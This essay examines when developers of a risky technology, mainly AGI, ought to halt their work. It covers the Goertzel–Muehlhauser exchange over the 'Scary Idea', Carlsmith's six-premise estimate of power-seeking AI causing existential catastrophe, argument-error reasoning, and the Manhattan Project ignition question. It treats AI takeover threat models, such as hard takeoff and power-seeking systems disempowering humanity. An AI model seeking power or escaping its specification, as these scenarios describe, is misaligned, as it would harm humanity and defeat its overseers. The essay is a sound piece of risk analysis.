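# Should developers of a risky technology stop when an argument, or only an intuition, says it will be destructive?

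## The question and the exchange that raised it

Developers of powerful technologies sometimes hear from critics that their work will probably destroy a great deal, perhaps the world. A developer here is a person or group that runs a research and development programme and can stop it. The warning may be an argument, with stated premises and reasoning that other people can inspect and dispute. Or it may be an intuition, a judgement that seems true to someone who cannot fully state the reasons for it. What the developer ought to do in either case is a question for ethics and the theory of knowledge, and physicists, biologists and computer scientists have all faced it. An exchange between 2010 and 2012 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with at least the breadth of human intelligence, raised the question unusually directly because the developer said what would make him stop.

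### The "Scary Idea"

The developer was Ben Goertzel, who was working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. His critics came mostly from the circle around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AGI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading thinker, had visited Goertzel's earlier company in 2000 to convince it to "maybe stop", as Goertzel recalled some 25 years later in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky. The institute helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel for a time held the title of its director of research.

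By 2010, readers under the institute's influence were filling the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody. He answered in October of that year with a long post, which also appeared on the site of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The position he attacked, and named the "Scary Idea", is that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear argument for it anywhere, so he assembled one from four claims that he had met in discussion and online:

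- A random mind from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the system improves itself again and again, its intelligence grows enormously, and people have little hope of stopping it.
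- A hard takeoff from a design without a proof of friendliness is highly likely to end in a system that does not respect the rights of humans to exist.

Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises, but he did not accept them, and he doubted some more than others. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. Human value seemed robust to him, because it has changed over the centuries and already takes many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds with any confidence, and he considered it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He had no strong sense of how probable any particular outcome of a hard takeoff would be if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

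Goertzel largely replied that he did not know whether the two premises about takeoff, which account for most of the danger, were true. That is a fair answer to someone who claims disaster is highly likely, but it does not show that disaster is unlikely. A developer who means to carry on would seem to need some reason to think it is unlikely.

The argument has its own weakness, because two probable steps need not lead to a probable conclusion. In Goertzel's summary, an AGI without provable friendliness will probably have a hard takeoff, and the takeoff will then probably produce a system that does not keep humans around. If each step has a probability of 0.7, the chance that both hold is 0.49. For the conclusion to have a probability of 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.95. Slower routes to disaster would raise the total, but his summary does not include them.

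Goertzel also conceded that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects or publish papers on how to build AGI, and should instead look for a design they could prove safe in advance. He doubted that such a design was feasible. A proof would have to assume laws of physics that physicists may later revise, and it would need a mathematically precise definition of "safety", which nobody knows how to write. If he was right, fully accepting the Scary Idea would mean giving up AGI for good. He did not discuss someone who thinks the idea has, say, a one in five chance of being true.

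Goertzel's own plan was to build early systems (artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers), study their ethics as well as their cognition, develop a theory from the results, and let humanity use it to choose its next steps. He listed halting development among the options for that later stage. He recognized that believers in the Scary Idea could not accept this plan, because they thought one of the early systems might itself take off before anyone had learned enough from it. Much of the disagreement over stopping was therefore about whether there would be a warning. Goertzel expected one, and he thought that holding back development in the meantime would lead to deaths that AGI could prevent.

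### What would make Goertzel stop

Two years later Goertzel discussed the matter with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. Much of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) is about how to reason in general. Muehlhauser presented logic, probability theory and decision theory as an ideal that finite minds can approximate. Goertzel replied that the theorems behind this ideal assume far more computing power than any real mind has, and that nobody has shown which method is best when computing power is scarce. He advised people to reason carefully but also to listen to "heart, gut and intuition", even when the reasons behind their promptings are not apparent.

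This makes the later part of the dialogue a little odd. Goertzel demanded a rational argument from the institute even though he had defended intuition, and Muehlhauser, who had defended formal rationality, had to admit that he could not point to one.

In his entry of 11 March 2012, Goertzel complained about a pattern he said he had met for years. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the institute gave a guest lecture in a course he was co-teaching at Rutgers University. By his paraphrase, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness behind it was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a random mind would have practically no chance of being friendly. He objected that nobody proposes to build a random mind, and that developers would give the system a friendly-looking set of goals and raise it among people. She then made the weaker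 claim that the risk was at least not zero, and that with such stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel named several other people from the institute who had had the same conversation with him. The account is his alone, and Muehlhauser accepted it only on the condition that Goertzel was remembering correctly.

Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or call it a common intuition among its members for which no such argument existed. It irritated him that people were telling others that he personally would almost certainly destroy humanity if he succeeded. He did not want to do that, and he would stop and "do something else with my time" if someone gave him "a rational argument that my work was most probably going to be destructive". Other people's "non-rational intuition" that it would be destructive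 did not make him want to stop. He promised to listen to arguments against his own intuition but, as "a fairly stubborn maverick kind of guy", expected to follow it over somebody else's.

Muehlhauser said he was glad to hear it. He stated publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after trying to formalise them. He did not ask what Goertzel would count as an argument.

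Goertzel had said that the argument need not be mathematical and that careful analytic philosophy would do. His model was a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on the prospect of a technological "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence. But an argument is easy to produce if all it needs is premises and a conclusion. One reader gave one in a few lines in the comments under the dialogue: takeoff makes the AI enormously powerful, its goals then become fixed, goals that miss any important human value lead to horrible results, and an AI has little or no chance of arriving at human values by itself. Goertzel had put together a similar argument in 2010, but he lacked a reason to believe the premises. So his condition for stopping has to mean an argument with premises that he finds credible, which leaves the developer to judge the case against his own work. A developer can hold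 to that condition in good faith and still never meet an argument that satisfies it.

The complaint that critics have no argument continued after the exchange. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three AI developers, report that critics tell them their work will destroy the world but offer "no standard argument to respond to". They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had just published, as the closest thing to a canonical case. Goertzel answered the same book and said his reply reached largely the same conclusion as his 2010 post. He now had a book-length statement of the case, which removed one of his grounds for complaint, but it did not bring him any closer to stopping.

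### Possibly and probably destructive

The condition also specifies a range of probabilities. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Work is possibly destructive, in a person's view, if their credence in disaster is above zero, and probably destructive if it is above one half. Goertzel's "most probably" requires at least the latter. In Goertzel's telling, Salamon began with a probability close to 1 and retreated to anything above 0. He was right to object that evidence for the weaker claim does not support the stronger one, and that being unsure how likely a disaster is does not justify a high credence in it. Goertzel (2015) made the point again in *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. He reduced the Scary Idea to three steps, the second being that it is "possible/highly probable"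 that the AGIs people create, and their descendants, will be indifferent to humans. He argued that critics can defend the version with "possible" but talk as though they had defended the one with "highly probable".

This is correct, but the two words don't distinguish risks finely enough for the decision. "Possible" covers everything from one chance in a billion to 49 in a hundred. Goertzel listed AGI among several technologies, including nanotechnology and biotechnology, that could wipe out humanity, so mere possibility does not set his work apart. One person who wrote to him in 2010 took the opposite extreme and equated going ahead without being "100% sure that it's safe" with committing the Holocaust. That standard would forbid nearly all research, because nobody is ever that sure, while Goertzel's would permit a project with a 40 per cent chance of ending the world. Few people would defend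 either standard without amendment, and neither Goertzel nor Muehlhauser discussed anything in between.

There is a further ambiguity in what the probability is a probability of. Goertzel spoke in one sentence of his work being destructive, and in the next of its being destructive if it succeeded. Leaving aside the harm that a failed system might do, the two are related by

P(disaster) = P(success) × P(disaster, given success).

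A critic might be 90 per cent sure that a working OpenCog would be fatal but give the project only a 10 per cent chance of working. Her credence that the work will destroy the world is then 0.09. On the first reading of his condition, Goertzel may carry on even if he agrees with her about everything, but on the second he must stop. The second seems closer to what he meant, since he was complaining about people who said what would happen if he succeeded. It is also harder to evade, because a developer who is working toward success can hardly be reassured by the likelihood of failure.

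Goertzel has since come to doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of disaster. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom in a 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he replied that there is no "rational way to estimate that" and jokingly offered π per cent. Asked whether he would speed up or slow down AI research everywhere if he could, he chose to speed it up, partly because he expected his own group to reach AGI first. But if nobody can rationally estimate the probability of disaster, nobody can show that disaster is more likely than not, and his 2012 promise to stop if someone showed this commits him to nothing. He could reply that a good enough argument would itself provide the missing estimate. Even then, his present inability to estimate the risk should weaken his confidence that going faster is safe. He told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous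 mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would stay compassionate as it modified itself, but admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty one would become compassionate.

### Strong intuitions and weak arguments

At the end of the 2012 dialogue, he had similarly said that the institute's people felt sure AGI would kill everyone but could argue only that it "might plausibly" do so. He himself felt sure that OpenCog could become a human-level intelligence, and a benevolent one if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that this "seems plausible". He told Muehlhauser, "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition."

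He then observed that in a modern democratic society a rough intuition is often enough to begin a project, even a large one, but getting someone else's project banned takes either a really ironclad argument or a good deal of public hysteria. His intuitions had been enough to bring in collaborators for OpenCog, and he predicted that the institute's would not be enough to halt it. He gave no evidence for the generalisation beyond his own case, though it is plausible as a description. Together with his admission about weak arguments, it implies, uncomfortably, that when both sides have strong feelings and weak reasons, the work continues by default and not because the reasons for it are better.

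The asymmetry applies to bans, however, and Goertzel did not need a ban to stop. A developer can drop a project on a hunch as easily as he took it up. Law and politics make it hard for outsiders to halt OpenCog, but that difficulty has very little bearing on whether its founder should have halted it himself.

*Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, took up Goertzel's remark about the puppet strings of reason. It asked what participants, who have the intuitions, and bystanders, who may have none, should do in such a case. It suggested that bystanders already weigh each side's intuitions by how reliable they seem, and that participants might do the same when making important decisions. Some commenters blamed poor communication. Another held that a strong intuition that someone cannot turn into a proof may be a sign of overactive intuition,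 and that the person should ignore it. Someone else asked whether mathematicians can justify the axioms of arithmetic without appeal to intuition. Even explicit arguments can rest on premises that people accept because they seem true, and most arguments depend partly on intuition, so the two are harder to separate than Goertzel's promise implies.

One commenter asked what Goertzel, the institute and the bystanders should each do if Goertzel's intuitions were somewhat better than the institute's, but not much better. For example, "should Ben keep trying to build OpenCog?" The reply, which did not quite answer the question, was that Goertzel's intuitions at least came from working on his own project, and that if they were substantially bad he would not manage to make any AI. On this view, an incompetent developer is harmless. But knowing how to make a system work is different from knowing what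 it will do once it works, and a developer could know a lot about the first and little about the second.

The commenter's question is a good one because it grants a view about who is more likely to be right and still leaves the decision open. Goertzel and Muehlhauser had mostly treated what the developer should believe and what the developer should do as a single matter. The evidence determines how likely the developer should think a disaster is. Whether to continue depends on that probability and also on how much would be lost, what the work might gain and what the alternatives are, so a developer who correctly puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent may still be wrong to continue. It is a further question what other people may demand. Critics might be entitled to ask for reasons, or for a pause, without being entitled to close a laboratory because of an intuition. The people who would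 die if the developer were wrong might also have a claim to be heard, even if the developer's estimate is the best anyone could make.

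## How much an argument for danger should change a developer's estimate

A developer who hears a rational argument for danger still has to estimate how likely the danger is. Doubts about the premises add up, as they did with the two steps of the Scary Idea, and a longer argument leaves more room for doubt. Suppose the developer thinks each of five premises is 80 per cent likely to be true if the earlier ones are. The probability that all five are true is then about 33 per cent.

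The probability of each premise has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. If five claims each have an 80 per cent chance when considered separately, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. Claims about a technology are often true or false together because they all depend on how powerful it becomes, and multiplying them as though they were unrelated then gives too low a figure. Even the correct product is only a minimum for the probability of disaster, since disaster may come in a way that the argument leaves out.

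### Six premises and a five per cent risk

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a calculation of this kind for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He divided the scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

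| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
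| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No premise has a credence below 40 per cent, yet the combined estimate is only about 5 per cent. Carlsmith did not put much trust in the exact figure. His estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He published the numbers because he thought they gave people something more definite to disagree with than a phrase like "significant risk".

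In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he left the six original credences unchanged. Raising his credences in the first five premises by only 6 to 12 points each, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, is enough to double the result. A developer who reads a calculation like this should therefore care less about whether the answer is 5 or 10 per cent than about whether small, reasonable changes could push it past the level at which the developer would stop.

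Carlsmith also discussed how multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may rate the later ones as less likely than they should. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an author can lower the total just by adding premises. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was weak protection, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using only one or two premises has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong.

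Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thought the total was wrong by much more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but called that number much too low. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, all six conditions in Carlsmith's model must hold for the catastrophe to happen, whereas in Soares's any one of several conditions is enough.

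Each independent route to disaster raises the total probability of disaster. With three such routes, each with a probability of 20 per cent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, so the chance of disaster is 49 per cent. This calculation fails if the routes share a premise. Every story about a catastrophe from very capable AI requires somebody to build very capable AI, so someone who accepts Carlsmith's 65 per cent for that premise cannot put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 above 65 per cent, however many stories he adds. The arithmetic is sound on both sides, but Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how many ways things can go wrong once such systems exist. A developer can at least estimate the probability of disaster by listing what must happen for it, then do the same for safety. If the two probabilities do not add up to one, he has reason to doubt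 his numbers.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Multiplying premises accounts for doubts about the premises that somebody has written down. It does not account for a missing consideration, a bad inference or a mistake in the sums. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for these. They point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that the calculation is sound. If X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the argument is sound, then

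P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The expert estimates P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the argument is sound (A). To get P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, the developer must also estimate P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound, and P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe in that case.

In their example, a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which brings the total to about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

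An error rate of one in a thousand is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. None of this evidence comes from risk assessments, and error rates may be lower in the hard sciences. But even with an error rate of one in 100,000, the chance of catastrophe in the example would still be about ten times what the report stated.

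According to Ord and colleagues, an argument is sound only if its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation are all good enough for the purpose. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at between 20 and 40 million years from its temperature and the way it conducts heat. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the planet, and rechecking his calculation would not have revealed the problem. A second argument that does not depend on the first is more useful than rechecking the calculation. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

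For extremely low figures, the calculation hardly matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the example of a physicist who spoke of odds below one in 10⁴⁰ that a particle collider would destroy the Earth with a black hole. Nearly all of a listener's credence in that disaster must come from the chance that the physicist made a mistake. The paper also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who called a prediction of low risk meaningless when its assumptions are much more uncertain than the risk. "Meaningless" is too strong, because a good safety argument still rules out the dangers it correctly describes, but a developer can't use its final figure as his credence.

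The formula works on arguments for danger as well. Suppose critics argue that a project has a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The developer thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that their argument is sound, and would put the risk at 2 per cent if it were not. His credence should be

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.196,

or about 20 per cent. He may describe himself, quite accurately, as unconvinced. He thinks the odds are four to one that the critics' argument fails, and yet he ought to believe that his work has roughly a one in five chance of causing a disaster. To get below 1 per cent he would have to give their argument less than about a 1.1 per cent chance of being sound, and also believe that there was no danger from any other source.

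Doubt about whether an argument is sound therefore changes a reassuring estimate more than an alarming one. In these examples it raises the one-in-a-billion estimate a thousandfold but reduces the 90 per cent estimate by a factor of less than five. Goertzel's condition for stopping, that his work would most probably be destructive, is still hard to meet. If the risk is again 90 per cent when the argument is sound and 2 per cent when it isn't, a developer would think destruction more likely than not only if he gave the argument more than about a 55 per cent chance of being sound. An argument with a lower chance could still justify a great deal of worry without obliging Goertzel to stop under his promise.

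A developer can also discount an argument twice. Carlsmith had two general doubts about his own argument: visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. He tried to allow for both in his credences, so a reader who cuts his 5 per cent again because "such arguments are usually wrong" may be counting the same doubt twice. The estimate of argument error may also be biased. Ord and colleagues warn that people who build models tend to reach the answer they want, so a project's advocates tend to find it safe and protesters tend to find it dangerous. The 20 per cent in the example is the developer's own figure, and he has a strong interest in keeping it low.

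An obvious objection is that this reasoning would stop everything. In *Should We Ban Physics?*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a proposal he had heard at a conference on global catastrophes. He thought it amounted to banning every experiment that creates a new physical situation, because any calculation showing that the experiment is safe could be wrong. He pointed out that such a ban would have prevented radiation therapy and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, although he did not think it obvious which policy would leave more intelligent species alive in the long run. Ord and colleagues consider the case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this is safe, but there is no known plausible mechanism by which it would destroy the world. *Not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two remote possibilities cancel.

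That reply works for pencils, but once somebody has described how a new technology could cause disaster, the possibilities no longer cancel. Even then, the formula gives only a probability, and the developer must still decide whether that probability is too high.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to make such a judgement about the whole planet. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how some of them worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a chain reaction that would burn the entire atmosphere and quickly kill everything on Earth. They could not test this by experiment, because a bad result would kill everyone, but they understood the relevant physics well enough to calculate whether it could happen.

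The main question was whether air, once ignited, would keep burning. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, but very hot gas loses energy quickly as radiation, and the reaction spreads only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a year after the first test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, so they did not expect a self-sustaining reaction. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis unsatisfactory. In the terms used here, they reported a very low P(X|A) but warned readers about P(not A).

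It is less clear how large a risk the project's leaders thought they were running. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. By her account, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly below that. He told her it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected this version in 1976. He said there had never been any such probability, because "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

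Buck's story is second-hand and dates from long after the event. AI Impacts notes that Compton lived for another three years without disputing it, and concludes that he probably did set the limit. Her account of the calculation is harder to believe, because comparing energy gains with energy losses gives a margin of safety, and it is hard to see how that could yield a figure slightly under three in a million. Either Buck misunderstood what Compton told her, or the number was somebody's judgement of how far to trust the physics.

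If Compton's figure was a judgement of that sort, he and Bethe need not have disagreed about the physics. Bethe's "simply impossible" is a claim about P(X|A), the probability of ignition if the theory, model and calculations are right, and it puts that probability at zero. Ord and colleagues observe that the overall probability can still be above zero, because the argument may be flawed. Someone who accepted Bethe's calculation, but gave it a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and thought ignition would follow in three out of a thousand such cases, would arrive at three in a million. Those inputs are invented, but they show how Compton could have accepted Bethe's calculation and still given ignition a probability above zero.

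Bethe might have replied that the margin was too wide for any believable mistake to close, and that for a few arguments in physics the error really is negligible. That is a fair reply, and few people were better placed to make it, but the later record of bomb physics counts somewhat against relying on it. In March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a device that its designers at Los Alamos expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. The designers understood the theory, but in their model they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Igniting the atmosphere would have required a much larger error, but experts in a hard science had still left out something important when they knew the stakes were high.

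The project's secrecy also made errors in the calculation harder to find. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to find errors of this kind, but only a small number of scientists and officials knew there was a calculation to replicate. One of the scientists later complained that the question had got into a document that went to Washington, and that officials kept noticing it and sending it back, so it was never settled. Yet this repeated questioning by outsiders was one of the few checks the project had. Outsiders question AI developers freely, but AI Impacts points out that the field has no agreed, checkable method of calculating the risk.

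### Rejecting a conclusion without finding the mistake

A developer who cannot fault an argument may still refuse to believe its conclusion. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this move respectable in his reply to sceptics, who had argued from plausible-looking premises that nobody can know whether physical objects exist. He was more certain of the pencil in his hand than of their premises, so he concluded that at least one premise must be false. Any valid argument can be answered this way, because if its conclusion is false, at least one of its premises must be false too, and logic alone does not determine whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

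If the premises of a valid argument are all true, its conclusion must be true, so nobody can consistently give the premises together a higher probability than the conclusion. A developer who thinks disaster has a 2 per cent chance must think the premises have at most a 2 per cent chance of all being true. He does not have to know which premise is wrong, but he cannot keep giving each of five independent premises an 80 per cent chance, because that would put the chance of disaster at about 33 per cent or more. If he spread his doubt evenly, each premise would fall to about 46 per cent. He may therefore reverse the argument in Moore's way, but he ought to become noticeably less sure of premises that seemed plausible a moment earlier.

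Yudkowsky has argued for a stricter rule. In the post *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, the LessWrong member XiXiDu proposed to "draw a line somewhere" when formal reasoning recommends extraordinary actions. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people who disagree with a conclusion ought to be able to point to a particular premise or step they reject. Another commenter objected that he could not find the flaw in most designs for a perpetual motion machine but was still entitled to conclude that the machine would not work. A third suggested reading Yudkowsky's "ought" more mildly, so that people may reject a conclusion without finding the bad step, but their failure to find it should bother them.

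The milder reading is better, and the perpetual motion example shows when the refusal is justified. The person who dismisses the machine has an excellent reason to think the conclusion false, the conservation of energy, which is supported by an enormous amount of evidence that does not depend on the diagram in front of him. A developer who dismisses a warning the same way needs a comparable reason. The usual candidate is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it has not ended. This record is evidence about the habits of people who make such predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the world, because nobody would be here to count a prediction that came true. Ord and colleagues report that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this flaw in a safety argument for a particle collider that had already been running for five years.

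Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended a different reason for ignoring a persuasive argument in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He found each unorthodox history of the ancient world he read convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and so on back and forth. He concluded that in a field where he could not tell good arguments from bad ones, being persuaded was very little evidence that an argument was right, and that he did better to keep the ordinary view. This is sensible advice for someone outside his own field, but it is uncertain how far it applies to a developer, who knows his system well, though perhaps not what it will do in the world. Alexander's reason for ignoring an argument is also no evidence against it. A developer who ignores an argument for danger on this ground is left with the credence he would have had if nobody had made the argument, which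 may not be low.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished sequence thinking from cluster thinking. In sequence thinking, a person builds one chain of reasoning, puts in a best guess at every link and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person considers what several perspectives recommend and limits the influence of any that might easily be mistaken, however large the numbers it produces. Carlsmith's six premises would be one perspective, and others might include the opinions of different groups of experts, the record of similar forecasts and ordinary caution about machines that nobody understands. Cluster thinking would prevent an eccentric argument from settling a decision on its own, but several of these perspectives could easily agree that there is danger.

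Philosophers who distrust extreme conclusions often have in mind Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so vast that even a minuscule probability of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Yudkowsky has said that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and XiXiDu pointed out that Yudkowsky could not name the faulty step in that argument either. The objection is fair, but it has little bearing on a warning that claims a substantial probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported public alarm at figures of 10 and 20 per cent from leading AI researchers. Those figures may be wrong, but a developer cannot reject them on the grounds that small probabilities make people behave foolishly.

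### Clever arguments for carrying on

A developer who distrusts clever arguments for danger should be equally wary of his own arguments for safety. Goertzel's plan for learning from early systems works only if those systems are too weak to do serious harm, their behaviour reveals how stronger ones will behave, people notice the bad signs, and there is time left to act on them. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the plan has a 41 per cent chance of working as intended. It could fail without causing a disaster, just as an argument for danger could fail while the danger was real. But it still depends on a chain of uncertain premises about an unfamiliar future, which is what Goertzel distrusted in the Scary Idea. His more recent mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI would remain compassionate is also a safety calculation, so any estimate based on it must allow for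 the chance that it contains a mistake.

Critics' arguments should be weighed in the same way. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to establish that agents with many different goals will seek power. If he is right, a central step in the argument for danger loses one of its supports. This is the kind of objection Yudkowsky asked for, and it should lower a developer's credence in the argument. How far it should lower the developer's credence in disaster depends on how likely the developer thinks power-seeking is without a theorem to prove it.

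Developers who throw out the clever arguments on both sides and continue still need some estimate of the risk, because continuing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the example of the engineers who had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. When a choice cannot be avoided and doing nothing is only one of the options, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because there are no others. A commenter on XiXiDu's post made a similar objection to falling back on intuition, arguing that a method that sometimes fails is worth improving, and that its failures justify trusting intuition instead only if intuition fails less often.

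XiXiDu had also proposed giving more weight to the consequences of being wrong about a conclusion than to those of being right. He meant this to restrain people who base their actions on enormous stakes, including those who worried about AI. But for a developer who concludes that his work is safe, the same rule favours stopping.

Anyone who discounts Carlsmith's six premises because arguments about an unfamiliar future tend to go wrong should discount his reasons for joining an AI company on the same grounds. Carlsmith himself has doubts about both sets of arguments. In 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. His 2021 estimate was narrower, covering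 only power-seeking systems and only the years to 2070. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk, and he believes the only viable defence of building superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, a type of defence he says people can also use badly. He expects to do good by helping to write the specification of how Anthropic's AI should behave, but he gives some weight to the objection that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey such a document. He also thinks the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be and does not treat it as decisive so long as his own work there does good.

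## How likely must disaster be before a developer should stop?

A developer who has estimated the risk still has to decide whether it is too high, and that depends on how good success would be and how bad disaster would be. Suppose that stopping has a value of zero, that the work brings a benefit B if it goes well, and that it causes a loss L if it is destructive. If p is the probability of disaster, continuing has an expected value of

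(1 − p) × B − p × L,

which is above zero only if

p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold, the probability of disaster above which continuing is wrong. The threshold is 50 per cent if the loss equals the benefit, 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the benefit, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times the benefit. By this reckoning, Compton's limit of three in a million would imply that he thought burning the atmosphere was over 300,000 times as bad as finishing the bomb was good.

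Goertzel wanted an argument that his work would most probably be destructive, which amounts to a threshold of at least 50 per cent. That is too high whenever the loss would exceed the benefit, because the developer then has a duty to stop before disaster becomes probable. If he demands proof that it is probable, he asks too much of his critics. He could reply that in his case the benefit is larger than the loss. The benefit does come out larger in some serious calculations, but he would have to make one, and Goertzel's promise contained no estimate of either the benefit or the loss.

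Both quantities are differences from what would happen if the developer stopped. If a safer project would produce the same medicines ten years later, B is only the value of having them ten years sooner. Assigning stopping a value of zero is a simplification, since rival developers might go ahead anyway.

### Waiting instead of abandoning the work

A developer can also pause, and resume once the work is safer. Suppose a pause would lower the risk from p to p′ at a cost of d, which covers everything people lose because the benefit arrives late. Going ahead now is worth B − p(B + L), and going ahead after the pause is worth B − p′(B + L) − d. Waiting is therefore better when

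(p − p′) × (B + L) > d.

A developer whose risk is below the threshold may still be wrong to go ahead today. If the loss from disaster would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10 per cent, so going ahead at a risk of 8 per cent is better than giving up. But if two years of safety work would halve the risk to 4 per cent, pausing is better than going ahead now unless the losses from waiting exceed 40 per cent of the whole benefit.

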